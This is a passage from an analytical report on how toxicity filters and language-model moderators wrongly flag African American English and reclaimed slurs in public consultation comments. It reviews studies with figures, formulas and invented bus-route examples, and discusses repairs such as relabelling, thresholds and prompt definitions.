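In a majority vote, other labellers can easily outvote those who know a dialect. Goyal and colleagues put the African American share of the US population at 13.4%. If a company chose five labellers at random from that population for each tweet, about 49% of tweets would have no African American labeller, and only about 2% would have three or more. The share of labellers who speak AAE would be lower still.

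Chen and Lee simulated several voting rules to see how much of the toxicity each group perceives would remain online. When a majority of five moderators decided, Black respondents remained less well protected than White respondents until about 60% of the moderators were Black. The simulation measured abuse that stays online, but a majority that doesn't share a minority's understanding can also remove harmless comments, which is the concern in a consultation.

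Some developers instead train the classifier to predict the proportion of raters who called a text toxic. If four out of five raters misread a comment in AAE as toxic, the training target is 0.8 rather than simply "toxic". The fifth rater's opinion lowers the target, but a comment that scores 0.8 still exceeds an organiser's threshold of 0.7.

### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

The effect of these labels is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier that gives each word a weight. In a version with only two classes, the probability that a text is toxic is

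$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{text})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where *x* is the number of times a word occurs, *w* is its weight and *b* is a starting value. Suppose *b* is −3. A text without any weighted words then scores 0.05. Adding one word with a weight of 4 raises the score to 0.73, whether the word appears in a threat or in a greeting.

Training raises a word's weight if the word often occurs in texts that labellers called toxic. When Sap and colleagues trained a model this way on the 2018 set, the two words with the highest weights for "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word in its -a spelling, both strongly associated with AAE.

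More complex classifiers also use the words around a term, but they can still learn the same association. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, the two sentences can mean the same thing.

They also trained neural networks on the 2017 and 2018 sets and tested them on labelled tweets held out from training. The network trained on the 2017 set wrongly classified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in White-aligned English (English typical of White users). The network trained on the 2018 set wrongly classified tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for White-aligned English.

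The first network was nevertheless more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), probably because most AAE tweets in the 2017 set were labelled "offensive", so a network that classified nearly all of them as offensive was usually right. An organiser who asked a supplier only for accuracy by dialect could conclude that this classifier favoured AAE speakers.

The 46.3% figure comes from tweets found by searching for hate-speech terms. Very few residents writing about a bus would use those terms, so the figure does not predict what would happen in a consultation. But the true error rate on the AAE tweets may have been higher, because the crowd workers' labels were treated as correct. When the workers wrongly labeled an AAE tweet offensive and the network agreed, that counted as a success.

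Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on each of their five datasets. They then applied each classifier to a separate collection of tweets, 1.1 million in language typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million in language typical of White Americans. They repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 tweets and counted how many received each label.

| Training set | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
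|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Hatebase terms | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2017, Hatebase terms | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2018, random sample plus Hatebase terms | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Activists as labellers | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 17 search terms | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Ten keywords and phrases | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The only clear exception was the "racism" label in the set built from 17 search terms, which the classifier gave to 0.1% of Black-aligned and 0.3% of White-aligned tweets. The row for activists still shows a twofold difference, although the researcher who recruited these feminist and anti-racism activists to label tweets thought they would know more about racism and sexism than ordinary crowd workers.

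### Dialect or profanity?

The figures in that table are rates of flagging, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which of the millions of tweets were abusive. An unbiased classifier would flag one group more often if that group swore or abused people more in its tweets. Sap and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect.

Both studies also had to guess the dialect, using a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. To build it, the three researchers matched tweets to census figures for the places where they were sent and identified words typical of areas with many Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. The model estimates how much of a new tweet's language belongs to each group. Sap and colleagues treated a tweet as AAE if its estimate for the Black group was above 80%, while Davidson and colleagues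 applied the same threshold to the average of all a user's tweets.

High-scoring tweets tend to contain the vocabulary, spellings and grammar that linguists describe in AAE, but individual estimates can be odd. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) shows a sample of supposed AAE tweets in which one consists only of "Smh", short for "shaking my head", with an estimate of 90%. A word-based model can also miss AAE in the bus comment, because the comment's words are ordinary and the AAE feature in "My mother 71" is a missing verb, which the model cannot count. The estimates are also a poor guide to who wrote a tweet. Among people who had stated their race in a survey, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE estimate and being African American.

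If the dialect model recognises AAE partly by swear words, researchers may have measured a bias against swearing and attributed it to dialect. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) provides some support for this. Davidson and Bhattacharya sorted 75,023 tweets from the 2018 set into 30 topics by which words occurred together. Most topics were at most weakly associated with AAE, but one, which they called "cursing", was strongly associated with it. On average, more than half the content of a tweet with an AAE estimate of 80% would come from that topic. They acknowledge that the dialect model and the labellers may respond to the same cues, which would exaggerate the link between AAE and abuse.

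Several results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time, and recalculated the correlation between AAE and each label. Almost all the correlations held, except the one for "hateful" in the 2018 set, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word, though the one for "abusive" rose slightly. Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word, and in most cases the difference between the groups shrank but did not disappear.

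Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race, so they didn't have to guess it from language. The classifier trained on the 2017 set gave tweets by African American users an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for White users. That ratio of 1.5 is lower than the 2.1 the same classifier produced for inferred dialects. Part of the drop is expected because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE, and part may reflect the flaw in the dialect model.

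Even a bias against swearing would matter, because people often swear without abusing anyone. In the "cursing" topic, Davidson and Bhattacharya found a fond but rude tweet about Mississippi. They doubted that most of their examples were meant as abuse, though one was a racist imitation of AAE.

There is therefore strong evidence that classifiers penalise words that AAE speakers use harmlessly, but much weaker evidence that they penalise AAE grammar on its own. The bus comment uses AAE grammar but no swear words, so the Twitter figures probably overstate its risk of being flagged. A comment saying that the driver "left my ass at the stop" would be more likely to be flagged.

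### What newer tests add

Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English, again sorted by the Blodgett model. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio that Ghimire gives as 1.8. The classifier flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at almost every possible threshold.

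This is a small test by one independent researcher, on one model whose makers now recommend a successor. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without checking them, so the "false positives" include an unknown number of tweets that were abusive. The median score for AAE tweets was only about 0.05, far below the mean, so most AAE tweets received low scores and a minority received very high ones. That pattern would fit a classifier that reacts to particular words more than to the dialect as a whole. Ghimire's demonstration tool includes pairs that differ only in grammar, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", but the 20,000 tweets are not paired this way.

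Direct tests of language-model moderators on AAE are hard to find. *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), an audit of image generators' safety filters, reports that those filters fail on prompts in dialect, but it still relies on papers from 2017 and 2019 for the claim that text moderation flags AAE.

Research on how developers build language models gives some reason for concern. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a study of chatbot answers, reviews this work. It reports that developers' automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from training text, and that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. It also reports that reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, were on average 4% less accurate on AAE texts. Other researchers found that models described African Americans positively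 when a prompt named them, but made negative judgements when only the dialect indicated race.

None of this shows how often a language-model moderator would reject acceptable comments in AAE, or whether instructions like the ones Sap and colleagues gave their workers would help.

### Retraining the classifier

Zhou and colleagues tested corrections on the 2018 set, leaving out spam. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to separate toxic from non-toxic tweets and then changed either the training data or the training method. They measured the false positive rate on tweets in AAE and overall performance with the F1 score. They also applied each classifier to 12,000 tweets by authors who had reported their race. The last column gives the share of African American authors' tweets that the classifier flagged, divided by the share for White authors.

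| Repair | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | F1 | Flagging ratio, African American to White authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 0.923 | 1.74 |
| Remove examples that simple models predict correctly | 16.8% | 0.919 | 1.59 |
| Keep only the hardest third of examples | 13.7% | 0.926 | 1.84 |
| Train with a separate dialect model | 16.1% | 0.923 | 1.67 |
| Relabel some AAE tweets | 12.7% | 0.916 | 1.53 |

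Removing biased examples requires no knowledge of anyone's dialect. If a very simple model can label a tweet correctly, it is probably relying on a superficial clue such as a swear word. Zhou and colleagues discarded two-thirds of the training tweets on this basis, and the false positive rate on AAE did not change. A second method kept the tweets whose labels RoBERTa itself found hardest to learn. This worked better on AAE without reducing overall performance, but flagging fell more for White authors than for African American authors, so the ratio of African American to White flagging rose. An organiser who checked only one of these measures could misjudge whether the repair had worked.

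Dialect-aware training starts with a small model that predicts whether each tweet is toxic using only the tweet's estimated dialect. The developers then train the main classifier alongside this model. Because the small model already accounts for whatever dialect can predict, the main classifier gains less from learning the same association. The developers discard the small model afterwards, so the finished filter can score new comments without dialect estimates, but the training tweets still need them, and the estimates are flawed. The gain was less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt to train a classifier not to associate AAE with toxicity, which produced only small improvements.

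The same technique had a much larger effect when used against a list of swear words, slurs and group names instead of dialect. Without repair, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 64.7% of the acceptable tweets that contained swear words. The technique reduced that rate to 44.6%, but it also lowered F1 from 0.923 to 0.869. Swear words help a classifier find abuse, so one that relies less on them makes more mistakes elsewhere.

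Relabelling gave the best result. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. If labellers had marked the original as toxic but a classifier scored the rewritten version as non-toxic, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets in the training data. When they checked 50 of these changes by hand, they agreed with 84% on average.

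F1 fell slightly, perhaps partly because the test tweets still had their original labels, so a classifier that had unlearned the labellers' mistakes would score lower. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and could introduce toxicity. They recommend having people write the paired versions and recruiting AAE speakers or experts as labellers. This costs more, and someone must still identify which training texts are in AAE.

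### Changing the threshold or the text

Most organisers buy or borrow a classifier and cannot retrain it, but they could set a higher threshold for comments in AAE. The aim would be to choose two thresholds, *t* for AAE and *u* for other comments, that produce equal false positive rates:

$$P(\text{score}>t\mid\text{acceptable, AAE})=P(\text{score}>u\mid\text{acceptable, other})$$

Zhou and colleagues did not test setting a separate threshold for each dialect. Choosing the thresholds requires a set of correctly judged comments in each dialect, and applying them requires estimating the dialect of every new comment. This repair therefore assumes more about the commenter than the others do.

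In the invented consultation, the filter flagged 13% of acceptable AAE comments and 4% of the others. A higher threshold for comments that the dialect model recognises as AAE could bring their rate down to 4%, but the model might recognise only 60 of the 100 acceptable AAE comments. If the filter still flagged 13% of the other 40, the overall rate for AAE would be about 8%, twice that for everyone else. The higher threshold would also let through more abuse in comments that resemble AAE, including racist imitations like the one Davidson and Bhattacharya found.

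Organisers could also have software rewrite every comment in standard English before scoring it, so that they need not guess anyone's dialect. Zhou and colleagues used rewriting only to correct training labels. In one of their examples, GPT-3 turned an invitation to retweet "if you fuck with this" into one to retweet "if you like this". That preserves the meaning, but the same softening could make a real insult look harmless. Haq and Saldías also cite research in which language models often distorted the sentiment of texts in AAE. *Not Safe for All* mentions a related technique called TADA, which adjusts the model's internal representation of a dialect to resemble that of standard English, without rewriting the text.

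An organiser who tried rewriting comments would have to use the rewritten version only for the score and give analysts the original. A careless rewrite could turn "The 14 be late every morning" into a complaint that the bus was late this morning, which a planner might reasonably ignore.

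## Why do filters misread reclaimed slurs, and do newer language models do better?

A reclaimed slur looks exactly like the insult it came from, and a single comment rarely shows who wrote it, for whom or with what intent. Classifiers also learn in training to treat words common in abusive posts as signs of abuse.

Language models can take in more of a comment's context, but those tested on reclaimed slurs did not use it reliably. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited eight such systems and found that even the best agreed only modestly with members of the communities concerned. Newer systems are now available, and neither this audit nor the other studies of reclaimed slurs used consultation comments.

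### One word, four uses

Suppose the consultation on route 14 also asks whether passengers feel safe at the stops. Three of the four invented comments below contain "dyke", a slur for lesbians that many of them have reclaimed.

| Use | Comment | What the organiser would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed use | "Us dykes from the Thursday choir all get the last 14 home. Please keep it." | Evidence of who relies on the late service |
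| Quoting abuse | "Two men at the stop called me a dyke and the driver shut the doors on me." | A report of an incident and of how staff responded |
| Answering abuse | "To whoever wrote that dykes should walk home: we pay the same fare as you." | The reply to an attack that may itself have passed the filter |
| Naming one's identity | "I'm a lesbian and I don't wait at that stop after dark." | The reason a passenger avoids the bus |

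The meaning of the first comment depends heavily on who wrote it. Without "us", a hostile neighbour could have written much the same sentence as a sneer. The second and third comments are mostly clear without knowing the writer, since "called me" and "whoever wrote" attribute the hostile use to someone else. The fourth contains no slur, so a filter that flags it is reacting to the name of a group.

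*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person who uses a slur both assigns someone to a group and expresses an attitude towards that group. Someone who quotes a slur reports another person's attitude, while someone who reclaims it replaces contempt with pride or affection.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), borrows a further distinction from the philosopher Robin Jeshion. In pride reclamation, a word such as "queer" becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members use a word among themselves but would still reject it from an outsider. Insular use is probably rare in letters to a transport authority but could easily turn up where residents reply to one another.

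Perspective scored all four uses too high in real posts. Chance and colleagues compared its "identity attack" score with the share of community members who wanted each post reported as hate speech. The score exceeded that share by 0.74 for a friendly post about getting drunk that used the n-word, and by 0.62 for one that mimicked a string of slurs to mock the people who say them. The gap was 0.55 for a post whose writer proudly called herself big, Black and the b-word, a sexist insult, and 0.50 for one that said only that the writer hated being called the n-word. These are among the worst mismatches in a set of 300 posts, so they don't show how common such errors are.

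### Does it help to know who wrote the comment?

Dorn and colleagues measured how much the writer's identity matters to the people a slur targets. They studied posts by gender-queer people, their umbrella term for transgender, non-binary and other people whose gender falls outside social norms. They began with three million tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these they picked posts that used an LGBTQ slur in an apparently harmless way but that Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled every blank with eight slurs in turn.

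Six gender-queer annotators judged whether the resulting posts were harmful, first assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the writer was an outsider. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member of the group wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. They were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, recalled an incident, answered abuse or discussed the word. They never judged a post harmful when a member of the group was recalling an incident. So the writer's identity matters most for reclaimed use, and removing a passenger's account of abuse at a bus stop is harder to justify than removing a reclaimed slur.

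An organiser could try to have software infer each writer's identity. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

Knowing a writer's identity may not tell an organiser whether a slur is reclaimed, because members of the same community disagree. Chance and colleagues collected about 12,000 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here a slur against gay men) and selected 100 for each word. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each selected post. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha for whether a slur was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

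Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some of it was personal, as with a trans interviewee who did not consider the f-word theirs to use and regarded it as a word that gay men had reclaimed.

Dorn and colleagues' annotators were much more consistent, agreeing on 83% of posts when they assumed the writer belonged to the group. This may be because Dorn and colleagues gave them a long definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training and asked the harder question of whether a use of a slur was reclaimed. An organiser with clear rules about what to remove may therefore find more agreement than the low alpha values suggest.

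### How "I am a gay man" came to look toxic

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early classifiers at Jigsaw gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. This happened because Jigsaw had trained them on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

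About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic would be

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

A classifier that saw the word would then have good statistical grounds for expecting abuse, even though the word itself is neutral.

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random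 passages did not help, so the gain came from the balance rather than the extra text.

The method suits neutral names for groups, such as "gay", because an encyclopaedia contains plenty of harmless sentences that use them. It contains far fewer in which friends greet each other with a slur, so developers would need other text to correct how a filter reads reclaimed slurs this way.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a site removes every comment above a threshold, people who mention being gay will have more of their comments removed. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, those people's comments may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes everything together after review, the bias may not affect the writers. An organiser can therefore reduce the harm from a biased score without changing the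 classifier.

### Reclaimed slurs and the first language models

Dorn and colleagues gave their posts to two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, and to three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They wrote three versions of the instructions for the language models. The first defined harm, the second added whether the writer belonged to the targeted group, and the third also included four worked examples with explanations.

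They report precision (*P*), the share of flagged posts that were harmful, and recall (*R*), the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. An organiser needs the false positive rate, which follows from these two figures and the share of posts that were harmful, *h*:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{R\,h\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-h)}$$

The table applies this formula, with *h* set at 15.5%, to the posts whose writers the annotators assumed were members of the group, so its false positive rates are estimates.

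| Model | Harmful posts caught, definition only | Harmless posts flagged, definition only | Harmful posts caught, with identity and examples | Harmless posts flagged, with identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | about 81% | 90% | about 37% |
| LLaMA 2 | 90% | about 70% | 78% | about 21% |
| Mistral | 65% | about 38% | 28% | about 11% |

Given only a definition, GPT-3.5 flagged most of the posts that annotators considered harmless. Worked examples helped considerably, although Mistral improved partly by flagging fewer posts of every kind, and so missed most of the harmful ones. Stating the writer's identity without examples helped much less, and the highest F1 score on these posts with that approach was 0.39.

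The particular slur also affected the models' scores more than the annotators' judgements. When the models were given only the definition, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores and at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

Dorn and colleagues stress that all five models did worst on posts that clearly came from a member of the group, such as those where the writer said "us", with no F1 score above 0.24. But the recall figures imply that only 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and with so few harmful posts, even a modest number of false alarms produces a very low F1. The same calculation gives GPT-3.5 a false positive rate of roughly 60% on these posts, compared with 81% overall. The models may therefore have made some use of the evidence that the writer belonged to the group, though far too little.

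The researchers chose original posts that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the error rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary sample of reclaimed slurs. Filling the blanks with different slurs also produced some sentences nobody would naturally write. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about why models fail than about how often they would fail in a consultation.

### Commercial services and harmless slang

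*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table gives the services' false positive rates on two of the study's four collections, Civil Comments, which has longer comments averaging 48 words, and HateXplain, which has short posts.

| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless texts flagged, HateXplain |
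|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% |

Consultation comments probably resemble the first collection more closely. However, the researchers used only Civil Comments on which all annotators had agreed, which makes the task easier than moderating a real discussion. Results also vary widely within each column, so the choice of supplier could affect a resident more than anything in the organiser's published rules.

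The problem Dixon and colleagues described in 2017 had persisted. In a third collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority or a majority group. The minority version scored higher most consistently for LGBTQ terms.

Two of the researchers examined 928 false positives by hand to see what kinds of harmless text the services misread. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of the errors in OpenAI's sample, 6% in Amazon's and 4% in Microsoft's. Replies to abuse made up between 6% and 9% of the errors at every service. These figures are shares of each service's errors, so an organiser can't use them to work out what share of reclaimed slurs each service would flag. Perspective's sample contained no reclaimed-slur errors,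 for example, but slurs used in other harmless ways made up 23% of its errors.

Filters also misread queer slang that was never an insult. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 slang terms from film and television subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts. They labelled the examples themselves and had 33 volunteers check a sample. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that developers use to clean training text for language models flagged 7.81% of the examples (about 266). A version of HateBERT trained to recognise implied hatred flagged 31.16% (about 1,061).

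Examples with reclaimed slurs tended to score highest, but expressions from drag culture, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", could score as high. Veloso and colleagues note that many of these expressions come from African American and Latine communities, so a Black gay resident could face this error as well as the dialect errors described earlier. Neither classifier is a commercial moderation service, and their percentages differ fourfold, so neither percentage can be assumed to be typical.

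### Eight language-model systems and one old classifier

Chance and Chang reused the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected to test four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison. Each had to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory use, but several could not do so directly, so the researchers translated their outputs into those terms.

| System | What it returns | What counted as "derogatory" |
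|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat | A label with a reason | The label itself |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | A label with a reason, plus scores for hate and harassment | The label itself |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | The probability that a text breaks a written policy | A probability above 0.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | Safe or unsafe, with a category of harm | Unsafe |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | Harmful |
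| Perspective | A score for identity attack | A score above 0.7 |

Chance and Chang compared each system's answers with the annotators' majority label using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the system and the majority agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. About 59% of the posts had a majority label of "reclaimed". A system that gave that label to a random 59% of posts would agree with the majority on about 52% of all posts. A system that used the label just as often but agreed with the majority on 66% of posts would have a kappa of about 0.30. A system that called everything derogatory would have a kappa of exactly 0, even though it would catch every insult.

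Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some systems did slightly worse than chance and the best did modestly better. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers designed it to screen what people ask of chatbots, and the posts were not requests, so the test is weak evidence of how well it does that job. But an organiser looking for a free replacement for Perspective could easily download it and would then lose every comment that uses a reclaimed slur.

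LlamaGuard 3 follows a published definition of hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which should exclude reclaimed slurs. It still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, almost always as "hate".

### Can the annotators' labels support these results?

For the n-word, the annotators agreed with each other no more often than they would by chance. Their majority label is therefore very noisy, and even an excellent system could not match it closely. The near-zero kappa values alone are not enough to show that the systems understand Black communities' language least well.

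Perspective's scores are better evidence of a problem with this word. Chance and colleagues found that it gave every post containing the n-word an identity-attack score of at least 0.40. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted a post reported was 0.42 when they assumed the writer was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the writer was an outsider. The two gaps were almost equal for the f-word, at 0.31 and 0.30, and were 0.18 and 0.22 for the b-word. Perspective thus scored posts containing the n-word much as these annotators judged them when they assumed the writer was not Black.

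The two labels also fit some of the four uses poorly. Annotators could mark a slur as reclaimed in one of two senses or as neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. Someone who writes "they called me a dyke" has not reclaimed the word, so "neither" would be a reasonable answer. A system could then be scored as correct for flagging a victim's account of abuse, a mistake that an organiser should want to avoid.

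The sample is small, with 100 English posts per slur. Nearly half of the posts (141) come from DynaHate, a collection of texts written to trick a hate-speech classifier, and are probably harder to judge than what residents would write. Chance and Chang also say in one place that Omni-Moderation produces scores and in another that it produces written reasons, without fully explaining how they obtained the reasons, so its results need particular caution.

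### Adding definitions to the prompt

An organiser can explain reclaimed slurs to a language-model moderator, which seems to give it an advantage over Perspective. Chance and Chang tested such explanations, which they call steering. In their plain prompt, they asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the steered prompt, they defined both terms and described eight contexts in which people use slurs, including quotation and replies to abuse. For ShieldGemma, they instead added a sentence to its hate-speech policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation.

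This audit treated WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 as having fixed policies, so it could not steer them. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues' review of Perspective research lists Llama Guard among the models that take a written policy as input, so an organiser might have more control over it than the audit suggests.

Steering raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. When Gemma 2 changed its answer, the new answer was usually right for all three slurs, while changed answers from Llama 3 and WildChat were usually wrong.

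The added sentence mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient, although its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the reductions were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the reduction was larger for derogatory posts. Chance and Chang warn that ShieldGemma would now miss more real abuse.

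This kind of leniency raises the F1 score because the score is calculated for the "reclaimed" class, and most of the posts were in that class. A system that labelled all 300 posts as reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved score. An organiser comparing suppliers should therefore ask how many abusive comments a system stops as well as how many reclaimed slurs it allows.

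Unlike the plain prompt, the steered prompt also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. Some of the improvement may come from this assumption rather than from the definitions, and the experiment can't separate the two. The assumption would be risky in a consultation because it would also protect an outsider who used the slur as an insult.

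The models' written reasons suggest that they repeated the definitions more than they applied them. After steering, "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory. Observations about the text itself, such as its emojis or affectionate tone, became less prominent.

Chance and Chang also asked the models to name the context of each slur, a task closer to distinguishing the four uses. With definitions, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 40%. WildChat's fell from 28% to 5% because it then used only three of the eight contexts. Even the most accurate model was wrong about more than half of the posts, although the annotators often disagreed about the context too.

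### What about more recent models?

All four general-purpose models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and three of them have fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An organiser can't infer from their results how a frontier model from 2026 would handle the same posts.

There is some evidence that newer models know the vocabulary better. Many slang terms in the SLAyiNG collection, such as "mother" and "read", also have ordinary meanings. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025, to find the sentences that used the slang sense, and checked its answers against their own. Its F1 score was 0.78, but in an initial test it scored below 0.7 for about a fifth of the terms. The model had a dictionary definition of each term and had to decide what the word meant, which is easier than deciding whether a comment containing it should stay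 in a consultation.

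## How much input is lost, and does the loss change the result?

Nobody appears to have counted the AAE comments that a filter removed from a real consultation, so any estimate has to combine one supplier's test on consultation comments, research on social media and some arithmetic. Together they suggest that a toxicity filter usually removes a small share of all comments. But even a small loss can change the result if the people who hold an opinion tend to express it in words that the filter flags.

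### Few consultation comments score high

PublicInput's *Introducing Google ‘Perspective’ integrations, and better sleep for communicators* describes a 2018 test that is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of this loss. The company ran comments from two consultations on its platform through Perspective, reporting scores from 0 to 100. In Virginia Beach, 12 of 1,403 comments on the city's Dome Site project scored 50 or more, as did 18 of 2,561 comments on a North Carolina road project. An organiser who dropped all of these would have lost at most 30 acceptable comments out of 3,964, or 0.8%.

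A lower cutoff would have excluded more comments. PublicInput estimates that staff would need 628 minutes to read every comment on the road project, but about 15 minutes to read those scoring above 25. If the comments were of similar length, about 60 scored above 25, roughly three times as many as scored 50 or more.

PublicInput, which was promoting a new feature, attributes the high scores to "bad actors" but doesn't report how many of the 30 comments broke any rule, and it gives no breakdown by dialect. Suppose 200 of the 3,964 comments were in AAE, and 10 of those were among the 30 with high scores. The filter would then have flagged 5% of the AAE comments and 0.5% of the others, but PublicInput's totals would not show this difference.

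More recent figures from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, also point to a low overall rate. Its members join with their real names and home addresses and often discuss local matters, so their comments probably resemble consultation responses more than tweets do. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report that before the filter was in place, comments that Perspective scored at 0.70 or above made up about 0.2% of comment views by members in four countries. Posts with such scores made up about 0.06% of post views. These are shares of views, so widely seen comments count more. The figures have no breakdown by dialect either.

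### How a small loss can remove a whole theme

Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 acceptable comments, 1,000 of them in AAE. The filter wrongly flags 10% of the AAE comments and 5% of the rest, and the organiser drops every flagged comment. These rates are invented, and much higher than PublicInput's totals suggest.

| Acceptable comments | Received | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AAE | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
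| Others | 9,000 | 450 | 8,550 |
| All | 10,000 | 550 | 9,450 |
| Share in AAE | 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

The filter is twice as likely to drop an AAE comment as any other, yet the AAE share of the remaining comments falls by only half a percentage point. An organiser who looked only at this share could reasonably conclude that the filter had done little harm.

Suppose that 60 of the AAE comments complain that drivers go past people waiting at the stop after dark, and that no other comments mention this. The filter removes half of the 60 because they use wording such as "drove right past my ass". The organiser's report lists only themes with at least 50 comments, so the remaining 30 are too few for the complaint to be included.

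The same formula describes both losses:

$$\text{share after}=\text{share before}\times\frac{1-q}{1-f}$$

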